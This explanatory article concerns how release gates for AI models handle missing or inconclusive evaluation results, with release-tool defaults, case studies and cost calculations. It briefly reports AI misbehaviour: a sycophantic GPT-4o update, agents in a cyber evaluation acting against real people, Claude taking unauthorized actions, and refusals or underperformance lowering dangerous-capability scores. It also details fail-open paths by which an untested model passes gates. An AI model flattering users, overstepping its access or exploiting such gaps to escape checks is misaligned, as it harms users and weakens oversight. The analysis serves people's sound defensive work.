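# Deployment gates for AI models when an evaluation cannot run

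## What is a deployment gate, and how can a check fail to give an answer?

A deployment gate is a decision point in the release of an AI model, or of a product that contains one. The model moves to the next stage, for example from a company's own staff to the public, only if it meets conditions set beforehand. Most of these conditions rely on evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether its code runs, how often it invents facts, and how much it would help someone make a weapon. The idea comes from software engineering, where a new version of a program must pass automated tests before it ships.

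Unlike most ordinary software tests, evaluations of AI models often take more than a few minutes and give different results when repeated. They can also depend on a second model to mark the answers, on another company's servers, or on testers who need special access. Any of these can fail when the evaluation is due, leaving the team with a model waiting at the gate and no result.

### One update, from candidate to users

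OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually full account of a single release, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter people and endorse their doubts and impulses.

The model began as several separate changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's engineers often test such changes individually and then combine them into a single model, called the candidate. The candidate must then stay unchanged, because a score applies only to the exact version tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the test report published with those models in September 2026, gives most results for the final snapshot and marks those from an earlier snapshot.

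The candidate then goes into the harness, the software that runs the evaluation, along with a set of test questions and the settings. The harness returns the candidate's answers, plus a log of each step if the model uses tools. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate that starts this run automatically when the main code changes. It tests a marketing assistant on a bank of questions that grew from 59 to 133 during the study.

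Scoring then turns answers into numbers. A program can do this when the right answer is checkable, such as whether code passes its tests. Otherwise a person or a second language model has to grade. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) uses a program where one exists and a model where none does.

A measurement needs a threshold before it can count as a pass or a fail. Maiorano set five thresholds: at least 80% of tasks free of faults, at least 90% of multi-turn research questions handled without losing the earlier context, at least a 95% pass rate on safety tests, sources in at least 80% of the answers that need them, and 95% of replies in under 15 seconds.

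The decision combines these verdicts with any judgement people add, and the result is an instruction to promote the candidate or not. For the April update, OpenAI had good scores on its offline evaluations, and users in a small live trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI rolled out the update over two days, Thursday and Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it started a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

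OpenAI was also running evaluations of hallucination and deception at the time, but mostly to track progress, not to stop a launch. Here, a check means an evaluation whose result the gate uses, so those evaluations were not checks.

### Where a gate can stand, and what can be undone

The same model may pass several gates on its way out, and a mistake costs much more at some of them than at others.

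| Stage | What promotion changes | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Merging a change | The change joins the main version that colleagues build on | Yes, by reverting it |
| Internal use | Staff and automated agents run the model on company systems | Access, yes; damage the model has already done, not always |
| Limited access | Chosen partners or a small share of users get the model | Yes, and few people notice |
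| Public release | Anyone can use the model on the developer's servers | Yes, within about a day, at a cost to users |
| Publishing the weights | Anyone can copy the files that make up the model and run them | No |

Developers have only recently begun to treat internal use of their models as a possible source of harm. In February 2026, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review of Claude Mythos Preview, a check for harmful or unintended behaviour, before letting staff use an early version widely, because it worried that the model could damage the company's own infrastructure. Anthropic later released the model only to a small number of partners, for cyber defence. In November, it added a 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier model for research into more capable ones. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company can verify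 such a wait.

Limited access lets a developer learn from real use while exposing few people. It can also be permanent. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. The public gets the stricter version, and vetted organisations get the other.

A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it quickly. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived at 5:21 pm on June 12, 2026, and the company announced the same day that it was removing both for all users. Fable 5 was back by July 1, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. But withdrawal only ends access. Rolling back GPT-4o did not undo whatever people had done on its bad advice over that April weekend. A developer that publishes a model's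 weights cannot even end access, since other people have copies on their own machines. A gap in the evidence that a team might tolerate before a small trial is therefore more serious before the weights are published.

### Why pass and fail are not enough

Zhang's gate either accepts the candidate as the next version or discards it. It focuses mainly on regressions, which are cases that the current version passes and the candidate fails. It records every case as a 1 or a 0.

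The gate works as long as every case gets a grade. If the evaluation harness crashes halfway through the candidate's run and the team enters 0 (fail) for the remaining cases, the record will show regressions that never happened. Entering 1 (pass) would hide real regressions. Leaving the cases out would hide them too, and the totals would still look acceptable.

In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) assessed systems that answer questions from a client's documents. They found that averaging over whatever data is available confuses "measured as bad" with "not measured". Their gate has four outcomes: promote, manual review, block and not evaluable. A missing result can never lead to promotion. If even one test case produces nothing to judge, the whole run goes to manual review, unless another case already blocks it. If no case produces anything to judge, the run is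 not evaluable.

A **missing result** means that a required check produced no usable result, whatever the cause. An **inconclusive result** means that the check ran, but its result does not settle which side of the threshold the model is on. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) contains both. The study registered 21 models, each through a particular provider. Six failed its conditions, such as those on the provider's service or the reliability of the responses, so their results are missing. The other fifteen finished, but one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an inconclusive result. Its provider had cut responses short, and its rank stayed undetermined. The study kept that model in the description but left it out of the main statistical tests.

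A gate can respond to a missing result in three ways. It can **fail closed**, which blocks promotion, or **fail open**, which lets promotion proceed without the result. It can also **hold**, which stops promotion until more evidence arrives or a named person decides, without rejecting the model. If nobody is assigned to decide, a hold is in effect a block. The manual review in Zeloni and colleagues' gate is a hold. Maiorano's gate also has a hold, but only for versions that narrowly miss a threshold, which go to the engineers. It rejects versions that fall below 70% of a target.

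A gate can fail open because of how it averages measurements, even if nobody chose that behavior and no line of code mentions missing results. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) computes a readiness score as a weighted average of the measurements that are present. In an invented example that uses the paper's formula and its 15% weight for faithfulness to the sources, five measurements are 0.9 and faithfulness is 0.3, which gives a score of 0.81. If the faithfulness measurement is missing, the score rises to 0.90. The harness blocks policy violations separately and lists missing measurements next to the score, so an attentive reader would catch the problem, but a script that only compares the score with a threshold would still use the inflated score.

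### How a check ends up without an answer

The causes differ mainly in what it takes to fix them. Some need only a second attempt.

The harness may crash, or finish without recording a result. In Maiorano's readiness tests, the measurement of answer relevance came back empty in every run. A worse kind of fault produces results that look complete but come from the wrong setup. Gray Swan, a security company that tests Anthropic's models, discovered that earlier runs labeled "without thinking" had left the models' extended reasoning switched on.

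A check may give no answer because a grading model or an outside service is down. In *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a provider error stopped one run of Google's Gemini at the first of six stages, and all six stages were missing from the results.

A check can also fail to give an answer because the run exceeds its time limit. Zeloni and colleagues put time limits on some of their automatic safety rules and record each timeout as a separate result, so that nobody mistakes it for a rule that found nothing. Time limits can also apply to people's work. GitLab, which builds other companies' models into its software tools, aims to validate a new vendor's model in 15 business days, but treats this as a best-effort target because it has to wait for the vendor's replies.

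In other cases, rerunning the check would not help because someone must first grant a permission or remove a danger. The evaluator may have no access to the model, or access to only part of it. Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave on its blocking classifiers, filters that can pass a risky request to an older model. In one of Gray Swan's coding tests, the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave 95% of the valid responses to requests meant for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 of the requests. The test fairly reflects what customers would get, since they have the same filters, but it provides little evidence about Fable 5.1 itself.

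Sometimes a test is unsafe to run. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a routine cyber evaluation in July 2026 in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations. The agents had open internet access, and some safety filters were off. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models after three incidents of its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

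The remaining causes lie in the test, which may be so easy that it doesn't separate models. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training could run a political influence campaign on simulated social media. The median scores in the two scenarios were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher danger level for manipulation. But Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the scores were near the test's maximum and the campaign's targets were simulated by Claude rather than being real people. The second reason is stronger, since that danger level depends partly on whether real people come to trust the model. The first is open to the objection that a near-perfect score on a test of harm is already an answer.

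Repeated runs may disagree. Maiorano published results from three runs of GPT-5.2 that used the same dataset, random seed and retrieval settings, and seem to differ only in how the harness weighted the final score. Those weights should not affect faithfulness, yet it came to 0.579, 0.597 and 0.626. With a threshold of 0.60, the first two runs would fail and the third would pass.

Sometimes a check gives no answer because nobody built it. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy in April 2025, although its staff had discussed the risk for a while. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for deciding which hosted models a business may use, gives a smaller example. One model passed all ten checks and then failed in production because it did not reliably return its output in the strict format that other software needed. The checks covered that format on an ordinary turn, but not after the model had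 reasoned at length. Unlike the other causes, a test that was never built leaves no empty slot in the record, so a gate that fails closed on every missing result will still let the model through.

### When a high score is the bad news

All of Maiorano's thresholds are quality checks, in which the reason to stop is poor performance, such as a low success rate or a high response time. A dangerous-capability evaluation, by contrast, tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, so a high score is bad.

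The same sort of skill can count as both an achievement and a risk in one document. Anthropic's September system card reports that Mythos 5.1 leads on most of its life-science benchmarks. It also reports that the model scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology questions with images, where human experts averaged 0.221, and that score counts towards the finding that the model may be able to help people make known biological weapons.

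Zeloni and colleagues refuse to turn a grading model's malformed output into a zero, because a zero would look exactly like a measured catastrophic result. On a quality check, the line of code "if there is no score, write 0" fails closed, blocking a model that may have been fine, which is a minor annoyance. On a dangerous-capability evaluation, the same line fails open, because the crash is read as proof that the model is harmless.

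A model that refuses to answer can produce low scores of this sort without any crash. Anthropic found that refusals were lowering results in its expert red teaming (experts trying to get dangerous help from the model) and in some automated biology tests. It therefore took several of the scores from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot that lacked the usual safeguards. That snapshot also occasionally refused or underperformed, but Anthropic judged the effect too small to change its conclusions.

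## What does pipeline software do when a result is missing?

A team can build a deployment gate from existing release software designed for websites and other ordinary programs. Each of these tools responds in some way to a missing result, even if the team has not checked how. The response varies between tools, and within a single tool it depends on whether the measurement came back empty, the check never started, the connection failed or the time ran out.

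### The measurement comes back empty

Datadog's *Set Up Preconfigured Deployment Gates* describes a gate that relies on monitors. A monitor automatically tracks a number, such as the share of requests that fail, and goes into alert when the number crosses a limit. The gate passes only if all its rules pass. A monitor rule can fail because a monitor is in alert or has no data, because the rule names a monitor that does not exist, or because the search for monitors finds none. The last condition guards against a misspelled search term, which would otherwise let the gate pass without checking any monitors.

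Dry Run mode can undo this strictness for a single rule or a whole gate. A rule in Dry Run does not count towards the gate's result. A gate in Dry Run always returns "pass", and the real result appears only in the app. The mode is meant for trying out a new gate, but if the team forgets to switch it off, the gate cannot block anything.

The monitor also has a setting for missing data. According to Datadog's *Migrating to On Missing Data Configuration*, a monitor that counts bad events, such as errors, should report OK when it receives no data. The gate then never receives a "no data" status that could make it fail. This makes sense for website errors, since an hour without data usually means that nothing broke. A safety evaluation that counts harmful answers is also counting bad events, but missing data there may mean that the evaluation crashed.

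Spinnaker, an open-source release platform, is more lenient. Its analysis service, Kayenta, evaluates canary releases, in which a small share of traffic goes to the new version while the rest stays on the old one. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* describes the default judge, the program that compares the two versions. If either version has no data for a metric, the judge labels that metric "Nodata" and leaves it out of the score. If every metric in a group is missing, the group gets 100, the best possible score.

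In an invented example, a canary needs a score of 80 to pass. One group has four performance metrics, three of which pass, so it scores 75. A second group has a single safety metric and a weight of 40%.

- If the safety metric fails, the total is 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 0 = 45, and the canary fails.
- If the safety metric is missing, the total is 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 100 = 85, and the canary passes.

A team can prevent this with the `mustHaveData` setting, which counts the missing metric as a failure and brings the total back to 45. Spinnaker also has a built-in limit that fails the canary if half or more of its metrics have no data. That limit isn't reached here because only one metric in five is missing. If the team had measured only one thing besides safety, the missing safety result would have been half of the metrics and would have stopped the release.

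A safety metric marked "critical" can force the whole score to 0 when it is significantly too high or too low. However, the documented automatic failures do not include a critical metric with no data.

The judge can also fill gaps with zeros. Spinnaker recommends this for error counts, where no data means no errors. If the error log breaks for both versions, the judge compares zeros with zeros, finds identical data and passes the metric.

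Some inconclusive results also pass, because the judge flags a difference only at 98% confidence. In one example in the documentation, response times rise by 23%, more than the 20% the team allows, but the metric passes because the data are too noisy to establish a difference.

Argo Rollouts manages releases on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. According to Argo Rollouts' *Analysis & Progressive Delivery*, a successful analysis lets the release continue, a failed one aborts it, and an inconclusive one pauses it until a person resumes or aborts it. Which of these results an empty measurement produces depends on how the team wrote the condition.

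Suppose a success rate has to be at least 0.95, and the measurement comes back as NaN ("not a number", which a computer returns for zero divided by zero, among other things). Any comparison of NaN with 0.95 is false, which has these effects:

- With only a success condition, "at least 0.95", the condition is not met and the measurement fails.
- With both a success condition and a failure condition, "below 0.95", neither is met and the measurement is inconclusive.
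- With only the failure condition, nothing triggers it and the measurement counts as a success.

The last case matters for tests of dangerous capabilities. The natural way to write such a check is as a failure condition, such as "stop if the score reaches 0.5", and an empty score would pass it.

When Argo Rollouts takes its measurements from Datadog, an empty result causes an error. The documentation offers a workaround that replaces the missing value with 0 and requires the result to be under 0.05. That may be harmless for a website's error rate, but under the same rule a dangerous-capability evaluation that crashed would score 0 and pass.

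### The check never runs

GitHub, where many teams keep their code, lets a team require a change to pass certain checks before it joins the main version. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, a check counts as successful if its status is success, neutral or skipped.

A GitHub workflow is an automated procedure made up of jobs. If a condition in the workflow causes GitHub to skip a job, that job reports success and the change can go ahead. If the whole workflow never starts, for example because it runs only when files in a certain folder change, the required check stays pending and blocks the change. An engineer who exempts a small edit from a slow test can therefore get either outcome, depending on where in the workflow file they write the exception.

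A job can also depend on an earlier job. If the earlier job fails, GitHub skips the dependent one, and the skipped job may not block the change. This is easy to miss because the skipped job formally counts as a success.

Merge queues, which line up changes and test them in turn, have the opposite problem, because a missing result can block a change that has nothing wrong with it. The workflow needs a separate trigger for the queue. Without it, the check never starts, no status arrives and the merge fails.

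CircleCI, a testing service that reports its results to GitHub, had planned to report skipped jobs as successes. In *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*, the company announced that it would instead report nothing for them, so that nobody could bypass a required check by skipping it. CircleCI's *GitHub App Integration* confirms that the change is live. If a team moves its safety evaluation to CircleCI from a service that reports skipped jobs as successes, those jobs may start to block.

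An old result can also hide the fact that a check never ran. GitHub guards against this by requiring a pass on the latest version of the code. Datadog's monitor rules do not require a version number, so a new candidate could pass because the previous candidate's safety score from yesterday is still in the monitor's time window. Teams can prevent this by setting up the monitor to separate versions.

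### The connection fails

Sometimes the evaluation works but the gate cannot retrieve the result. Argo Rollouts' *FAQ* uses "failure" for a measurement whose value was not good enough, and "error" for a measurement the software could not take, for instance because the address was wrong.

Argo Rollouts tolerates no failed measurements unless the team raises the limit, but it allows some errors. A copy of its source code on pkg.go.dev (2020), a documentation site for Go software, lists a default limit of four consecutive errors, with ten seconds between attempts. A demonstration by KodeKloud, a training company, shows the same limit, requiring fewer than five consecutive errors to pass. When an analysis is aborted in KodeKloud's demonstration, the software shuts down the new version and leaves users on the old one. A short network fault therefore causes a few retries, while a lasting one blocks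 the release.

An analysis can stay within both limits without a single successful measurement. In *Analysis Run Returns Successful Phase When All Measurement Phases Are Either Errored Or Failed*, a user, viv-ng, reported an analysis that ended as successful although every measurement had failed or errored. The template allowed two failures. Neither count may have exceeded its limit, since Argo Rollouts marks an analysis that ends early as successful unless it has exceeded the failure limit.

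Kubernetes has its own gate, the admission webhook. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes it as a callback. When someone asks the system to make a change, it sends the request to another program, which can refuse it. A team could use a webhook to reject any model that has not passed a safety evaluation.

If the webhook does not answer, the outcome depends on a setting called `failurePolicy`. By default the system rejects the request, according to Outshift by Cisco, which calls this a serious problem. A bug, an invalid certificate or a webhook that is not running can each block valid changes. An add-on may not follow the platform's default. KEDA, for example, is an add-on that adjusts how many copies of a program are running. KEDA's *Admission Webhooks*, for version 2.13, explains that its webhooks come set to `Ignore`, so an outage does not block anything, and that a team that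 always wants the validation has to choose `Fail`.

Datadog provides a sample script for teams that want to call its gate from their own pipeline. The script tries up to three times, five seconds apart, to start an evaluation. If Datadog's servers return an error each time, the script reports success. The stated reason is resilience to failures of the service. But if the script cannot reach the servers at all, it fails, because it receives neither a server error nor an evaluation number.

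Once an evaluation has started, server errors no longer lead to a pass. The script checks for a verdict every 15 seconds and fails if there is none after three hours. An outage that begins just before the first request can therefore let a release through, while a long outage that begins a minute later blocks it.

The script also contains a counting mistake. After the three attempts, it checks whether the counter stands at 3 and, if so, treats all attempts as failed. But the counter also stands at 3 when the third attempt succeeds. The script then reports success while the evaluation is still running, without waiting for its result. Users of Datadog's ready-made command or its GitHub add-on do not need the script, because both have a `fail-on-error` setting for unexpected errors.

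### The time runs out

A slow evaluation may still be running when the release is due to move on. Argo Rollouts can run an analysis as a step of the release, which pauses the release until the analysis is complete. It can also run the analysis in the background while the new version receives increasing traffic, and it stops the analysis when the last step of the release is done.

In the documentation's main example, the new version goes from 20% of traffic to all of it in 40 minutes, and the analysis starts after the first ten, which leaves half an hour for it to run. If a team used an hour-long safety evaluation there, the release would finish first. The software would then end the analysis and record it as successful without the evaluation's result, unless there had already been too many failures.

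Argo Rollouts does this more directly in a blue-green release, which switches all traffic from the old version to the new one at once. Normally the software waits for the analysis to finish before it switches. If the team has set `autoPromotionSeconds`, which is off by default, the software waits only that long, then marks the unfinished analysis successful and switches anyway. Someone who reads the log later cannot tell from the word "successful" whether the evaluation passed or ran out of time.

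### The defaults side by side

| Tool | Event | Default outcome | Setting that changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog gate | A monitor has no data, or no monitor matches | Blocks | Dry Run, or a monitor that reports OK on missing data |
| Datadog sample script | Server errors on all three attempts to start | Passes | The team has to edit the script |
| Datadog sample script | No verdict after three hours | Blocks | The time limit in the script |
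| GitHub | A condition skips the job | Passes | The condition |
| GitHub | The job depends on one that failed | May pass | `always()`, which runs the job anyway |
| GitHub | The workflow never starts | Blocks | The workflow's triggers, or the list of required checks |
| CircleCI | A job is skipped | Reports no status, so a required check cannot pass | None described |
| Argo Rollouts | A measurement is NaN | Blocks, holds or passes, depending on the condition | The success and failure conditions |
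| Argo Rollouts | The software cannot take a measurement | Retries, then aborts at the fifth error in a row | The limit on consecutive errors |
| Argo Rollouts | A background analysis is unfinished when the release completes | Passes | Running the analysis as a step |
| Spinnaker | A metric has no data | Leaves it out of the score; blocks if half or more are missing | `mustHaveData`, `nanStrategy` |
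| Kubernetes webhook | The webhook does not answer | Blocks | `failurePolicy: Ignore` |
| KEDA webhook | The webhook does not answer | Passes | `failurePolicy: Fail` |
| Maiorano's readiness harness | A measurement is missing | Leaves it out of the score and lists it beside the score | None described |

### One crash, two outcomes

Suppose a team runs a safety evaluation on every candidate model, but for one candidate the harness runs out of memory and stops before writing a score.

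In one possible setup, the harness sends its scores to Datadog, and the gate has a rule that checks a monitor on those scores. After the crash, no score arrives, and the monitor enters the "no data" state once its time window is empty. The rule then fails, which fails the gate and stops the pipeline before it deploys the model.

Now suppose the team uses GitHub and splits the work into two jobs. The first runs the harness, and the second compares the scores with the threshold. The team makes the second job the required check because the decision happens there. The crash makes the first job fail. GitHub skips the second job because it depends on the first, and a skipped job counts as successful. The page shows a failed evaluation, but the change can go ahead because the evaluation job is not the required check.

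GitHub's suggested fix is to add `always()` to the second job so that it runs even after a failure. The job then has no scores to read, so its result depends on the team's own code. The job will fail if the script requires a score, but a script that counts harmful answers will find none in the empty folder and pass.

Small changes would reverse both outcomes. The model would pass the Datadog gate despite the crash if the monitor counted harmful answers and reported OK on missing data, and GitHub would block the model if the team required both jobs. Choosing a strict tool therefore doesn't guarantee that a crash will block the model. The simplest way to test a particular gate is to crash the evaluation on purpose and see whether the model still passes.

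### Gates made for language models

Software designed for AI evaluations does not necessarily handle the problem better. Maiorano's readiness harness averages whatever measurements are present. Leaving some out is reasonable because the harness tests different kinds of tasks, and not every measurement applies to each. For example, looking up a scientific claim involves no workflow to complete, and sorting customers' support tickets involves no search through documents. But the formula treats a measurement that is missing when it should be present the same way as one that does not apply. Only the exported report preserves the difference, by showing the lost score for answer relevance as an empty value and not as 0.

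Maiorano tested the harness's separate rule for blocking policy violations by removing key safety constraints from the instructions for two sets of tickets. The share of answers that complied with policy fell by 97 percentage points in one set and 93 in the other, and the gate rejected both versions. This is good evidence that the gate works when violations are recorded, but the paper gives no rule for a policy check that crashes and records nothing.

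The harness can resume an interrupted run where it stopped, which recovered work after lost connections and machine restarts. For the main comparison of models, Maiorano kept the latest valid run of each configuration, with no evaluator errors, so all 162 results were complete. This is a fair way to compare models, but it doesn't show how often a gate would have had to decide without a valid run.

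The other system, the gate for a marketing assistant, has an explicit decision engine with the outcomes promote, hold and rollback. Maiorano prints its logic as a short program that calculates the five measures, then returns "rollback" if any is below 70% of its target, then "hold" if any is below its target, and otherwise "promote".

The program has no branch for a missing metric, and it returns "promote" whenever no comparison is true. It is written in the style of Python, where the result would depend on how the metric is missing. If the metric is absent from the list or has an empty value, the program would stop with an error and return no decision. The surrounding pipeline would then determine whether the release is blocked. If the value is NaN ("not a number"), both comparisons would be false and the program would return "promote".

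A missing result could occur without any unusual fault. Evidence coverage, for example, is the number of answers that cite sources divided by the number of tests that require sources. If none of those tests was completed, the calculation is zero divided by zero. Plain Python stops with an error, but common numerical libraries return NaN ("not a number") and continue.

The printed program cannot be exactly what ran in the study, though. It treats low values as bad for every measure, including response time, where lower is better and the target is under 15,000 milliseconds. All 38 runs in the study were faster than that, so the printed program would have promoted none of them, yet the actual gate promoted 36. The actual gate must therefore contain logic that the paper leaves out, which may include a rule for missing metrics.

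Maiorano recalculated the study's decisions for the 38 runs with parts of the gate removed. The full gate had rejected two builds, both because only 50% of the answers that needed sources had them. Without the evidence coverage metric, it would have promoted both. A gate that skips missing metrics would therefore have promoted them if the evidence measurement had crashed on those runs. Removing the safety metric changed no decisions, because safety scores were above the threshold in every run. Two bad builds are too few to estimate how often a missing metric would change a decision.

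## Should a missing result block the release?

If a team doesn't decide whether a missing result should block a release, the defaults of its release software determine what happens. To decide, the team can weigh the harm it risks by releasing without the result against what it would lose by waiting for it.

### The price of waiting

Let q be the chance that the candidate has a serious defect, given what the team already knows. Let s be the share of such defects that the check would catch, H the harm from releasing a defective model, and D the loss from waiting until the check can run. D covers the engineers' time and whatever users and the company lose by getting the new version later.

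If the team releases now, the expected harm is q × H. If it waits, the check catches a share s of the defects, so the expected harm falls to q × (1 − s) × H, but the team pays D. Waiting therefore pays when

q × s × H > D

This leaves out false alarms, where the check fails a sound model. False alarms make waiting a little less attractive, because the team sometimes waits for a result and then spends more time looking for a defect that doesn't exist.

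Suppose 1% of candidates have a serious defect, the check catches 80% of them, a defective release does $5 million of harm, and waiting costs $50,000. The expected saving from waiting is 0.01 × 0.8 × $5 million = $40,000. That is less than the $50,000, so the team should release.

Waiting breaks even at q = D / (s × H), which is 1.25% here, so the team only has to judge whether q, the chance of a defect, is above or below that. The formula also gives a time limit. If each day of waiting costs $10,000, the result is worth waiting up to four days for.

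### A crash can be evidence

The calculation above assumes that a missing result is not evidence for or against the candidate. That is right when the cause has nothing to do with the candidate. For example, if the company that hosts the grading model has an outage, good and bad candidates alike lose their results.

Many crashes are related to the candidate model. A defective model may keep generating text until the harness runs out of time or memory, or return output so malformed that the scoring program cannot read it. In these cases, the defect the team is looking for may have caused the crash.

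Suppose the harness crashes on 20% of defective models and 4% of sound ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 are defective, and 20 of those crash the harness. Of the 9,900 sound candidates, 396 crash it. A crash therefore raises q, the probability that the model is defective, from 1% to 20/416, or about 4.8%. The expected saving from waiting rises to about $192,000, almost four times the cost, so the team should now wait.

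Much weaker evidence would have justified blocking the release in this example, since a crash need only be about a quarter more likely on a defective model than on a sound one. If the check had run and passed, q would have fallen to about 0.2%, so a gate that treats this crash as a pass underestimates the risk by a factor of more than 20.

The first step is to run the check again, since a second attempt often produces the result. If it crashes again, q rises further, to about 20% if the two crashes are independent. They rarely are, because whatever broke the first run is probably still there, so the second crash is usually weaker evidence than the first.

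A team can estimate its own crash rates by comparing old crashes with defects found later. This requires a record of which results were missing and why, which a gate destroys if it writes "failed" or 0 for every crash. If the harness stopped halfway, the answers it had already scored are also evidence.

### When the check does the damage

One argument for failing open is that checks are software, and software breaks. If everything that depends on a broken check has to stop, the check itself causes harm. This happened in 2025 at Google and Cloudflare, which much of the internet relies on.

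Google Cloud rents computing to other businesses. Its Service Control program checks each request, for example to confirm that the customer has permission and is within its quota. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, whose online checkout depended on Google Cloud, reprints Google's full report on the outage of June 12, 2025. Google had added a new quota check to Service Control on May 29. On June 12, a policy change with blank fields reached every region within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed repeatedly worldwide. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished switching off the faulty code within 40, but one of the largest regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google promised to make Service Control fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one of its checks breaks.

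Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites and screens out attacks and bots. According to Cloudflare (2025), a faulty database query on November 18 doubled the size of a file that its bot detector reads. The detector had room for 200 features, the traits it uses to recognise bots, and normally used about 60. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software that routes traffic failed along with the detector. Visitors to customers' sites saw error pages, and core traffic was largely back to normal after about three hours.

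Sites on Cloudflare's older routing software stayed up, but every visitor got a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots turned real people away. In a deployment gate, a zero in place of a missing score can have the opposite effect and let a dangerous model through.

A second outage, on December 5, lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. Cloudflare (2025) explained that engineers were rolling out urgent protection against a security hole in React, a popular library for building websites. An internal testing tool could not handle the change. Nobody needed the tool at that moment, so the engineers switched it off. The instruction to switch it off went to every server within seconds and triggered a bug that had been in the code for years.

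These cases support failing open less than they seem to. In December, a testing tool did get in the way of an urgent fix, which was being rolled out gradually. But the outage came from a second change, which removed the tool and skipped the gradual rollout. Google rolled out its faulty code region by region, but only a policy change could trigger that code, and none occurred during the rollout. The new code therefore produced no test result, and Google's process treated that as success.

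Both companies responded by loosening their live checks and tightening their release gates. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the plan it published after the two outages, calls for traffic to keep flowing when the bot detector breaks. It also calls for changes to settings, which used to reach the whole network at once, to go through the same series of gates as new software. Google promised to roll out policy data in stages and to keep new features in critical programs off by default.

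### A live service is not a release

The two companies could do both without contradicting themselves because blocking does much more harm in a live check than in a release gate. When a live check blocks, it cuts people off from a service that was working a minute ago, and D grows with every minute. Wrongly letting a request through may only admit one bot to one website. When a release gate blocks, users keep the version they already have, but a wrong pass can expose all of them to a bad one.

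Cloudflare (2026), in its report on the finished work, said that if a new settings file is unreadable, the system keeps using the last good one. Only if there is no good one does it fail open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none. A release gate that blocks a model also keeps the last good version in use, so the outages are poor evidence for releasing untested models. The US nuclear regulator lets a plant that has missed a routine test keep operating for a limited time while it completes the test, but a running plant is more like Cloudflare's live service than a model awaiting release.

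Failing open makes more sense when the current model has a fault that the candidate fixes. Suppose the fault costs users $40,000 a day and the crashed check will take five days to fix. Waiting now costs an extra $200,000, which brings D to $250,000. That is more than the $192,000 the team expects to save by waiting, so it should release the candidate despite the crash. It should first see whether it can roll back to an earlier version that passed its checks, since that would remove most of the urgency. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025.

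Strict controls can also slow down repairs, and emergency access is much safer when staff have rehearsed it than when they improvise. During both outages, Cloudflare's own security systems kept staff from tools they needed. The company has since built backup access to 18 key services and practised using it with more than 200 staff.

The remaining worry is that staff will learn to get around a gate that keeps blocking good models. Neither Google nor Cloudflare described this happening, but the worked example shows how it could. Of the 416 crashes, 396 happened on sound models, so about 95% of the blocks will look pointless afterwards.

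Over those 10,000 candidates, blocking on every crash costs 416 × $50,000, or about $21 million, and catches 16 defective models that would have done $80 million of harm. The net gain is about $59 million. The runs that finish catch another 64 defective models, which saves $320 million. If the pointless blocks led staff to override 19% of these genuine failures, the company would lose more than the $59 million it gained. A team that blocks on crashes therefore has to keep its harness reliable enough that staff do not start overriding genuine failures.

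### What blocking protects

H depends heavily on how long the harm can go on. Suppose a defect does $1 million of harm a day. If a developer runs the model on its own servers and withdraws it after five days, the harm is $5 million, as in the example. If the developer has published the weights and people use them for a year, the harm is $365 million. The expected saving from waiting is then $2.9 million, far more than the $50,000 cost of the delay, even at the original q of 1%, with no crash to raise suspicion.

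A team that waits can usually still release the next week, but a release can be harder to reverse. Even AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, which opposes holding open models back, grants that they may be impossible to withdraw if their dangerous capabilities are discovered only after release.

Failing open also gives a team an incentive to leave an unwelcome test broken, because a missing result lets the launch go ahead while a bad result would stop it. The team can do this without sabotage, by putting off repairs to the test harness. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of proposed treaties, that developers may have a conflict of interest when they design and run tests that could expose risks in their own products.

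This would change the crash rates in the worked example. Suppose that under a lenient gate, staff who suspect a problem are slower to repair the test, so results are missing for half of the defective models and 5% of the sound ones. The lenient gate would then have raised the chance that a model with a missing result is defective from 4.8% to 9.2%.

A strict gate gives the launch team a reason to repair the harness, but also to leave the test off the list of required checks or replace it with an easier one that always finishes. A strict gate therefore needs someone outside the launch team to control that list.

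### Who has to show what

For dangerous capabilities, the argument is often about the burden of proof. A missing evaluation blocks the release if the developer has to show that the model is safe, but not if someone has to show that the model is dangerous before it can be stopped. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Luca Righetti, who expects that policymakers will need proof of danger, with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to supply evidence of safety.

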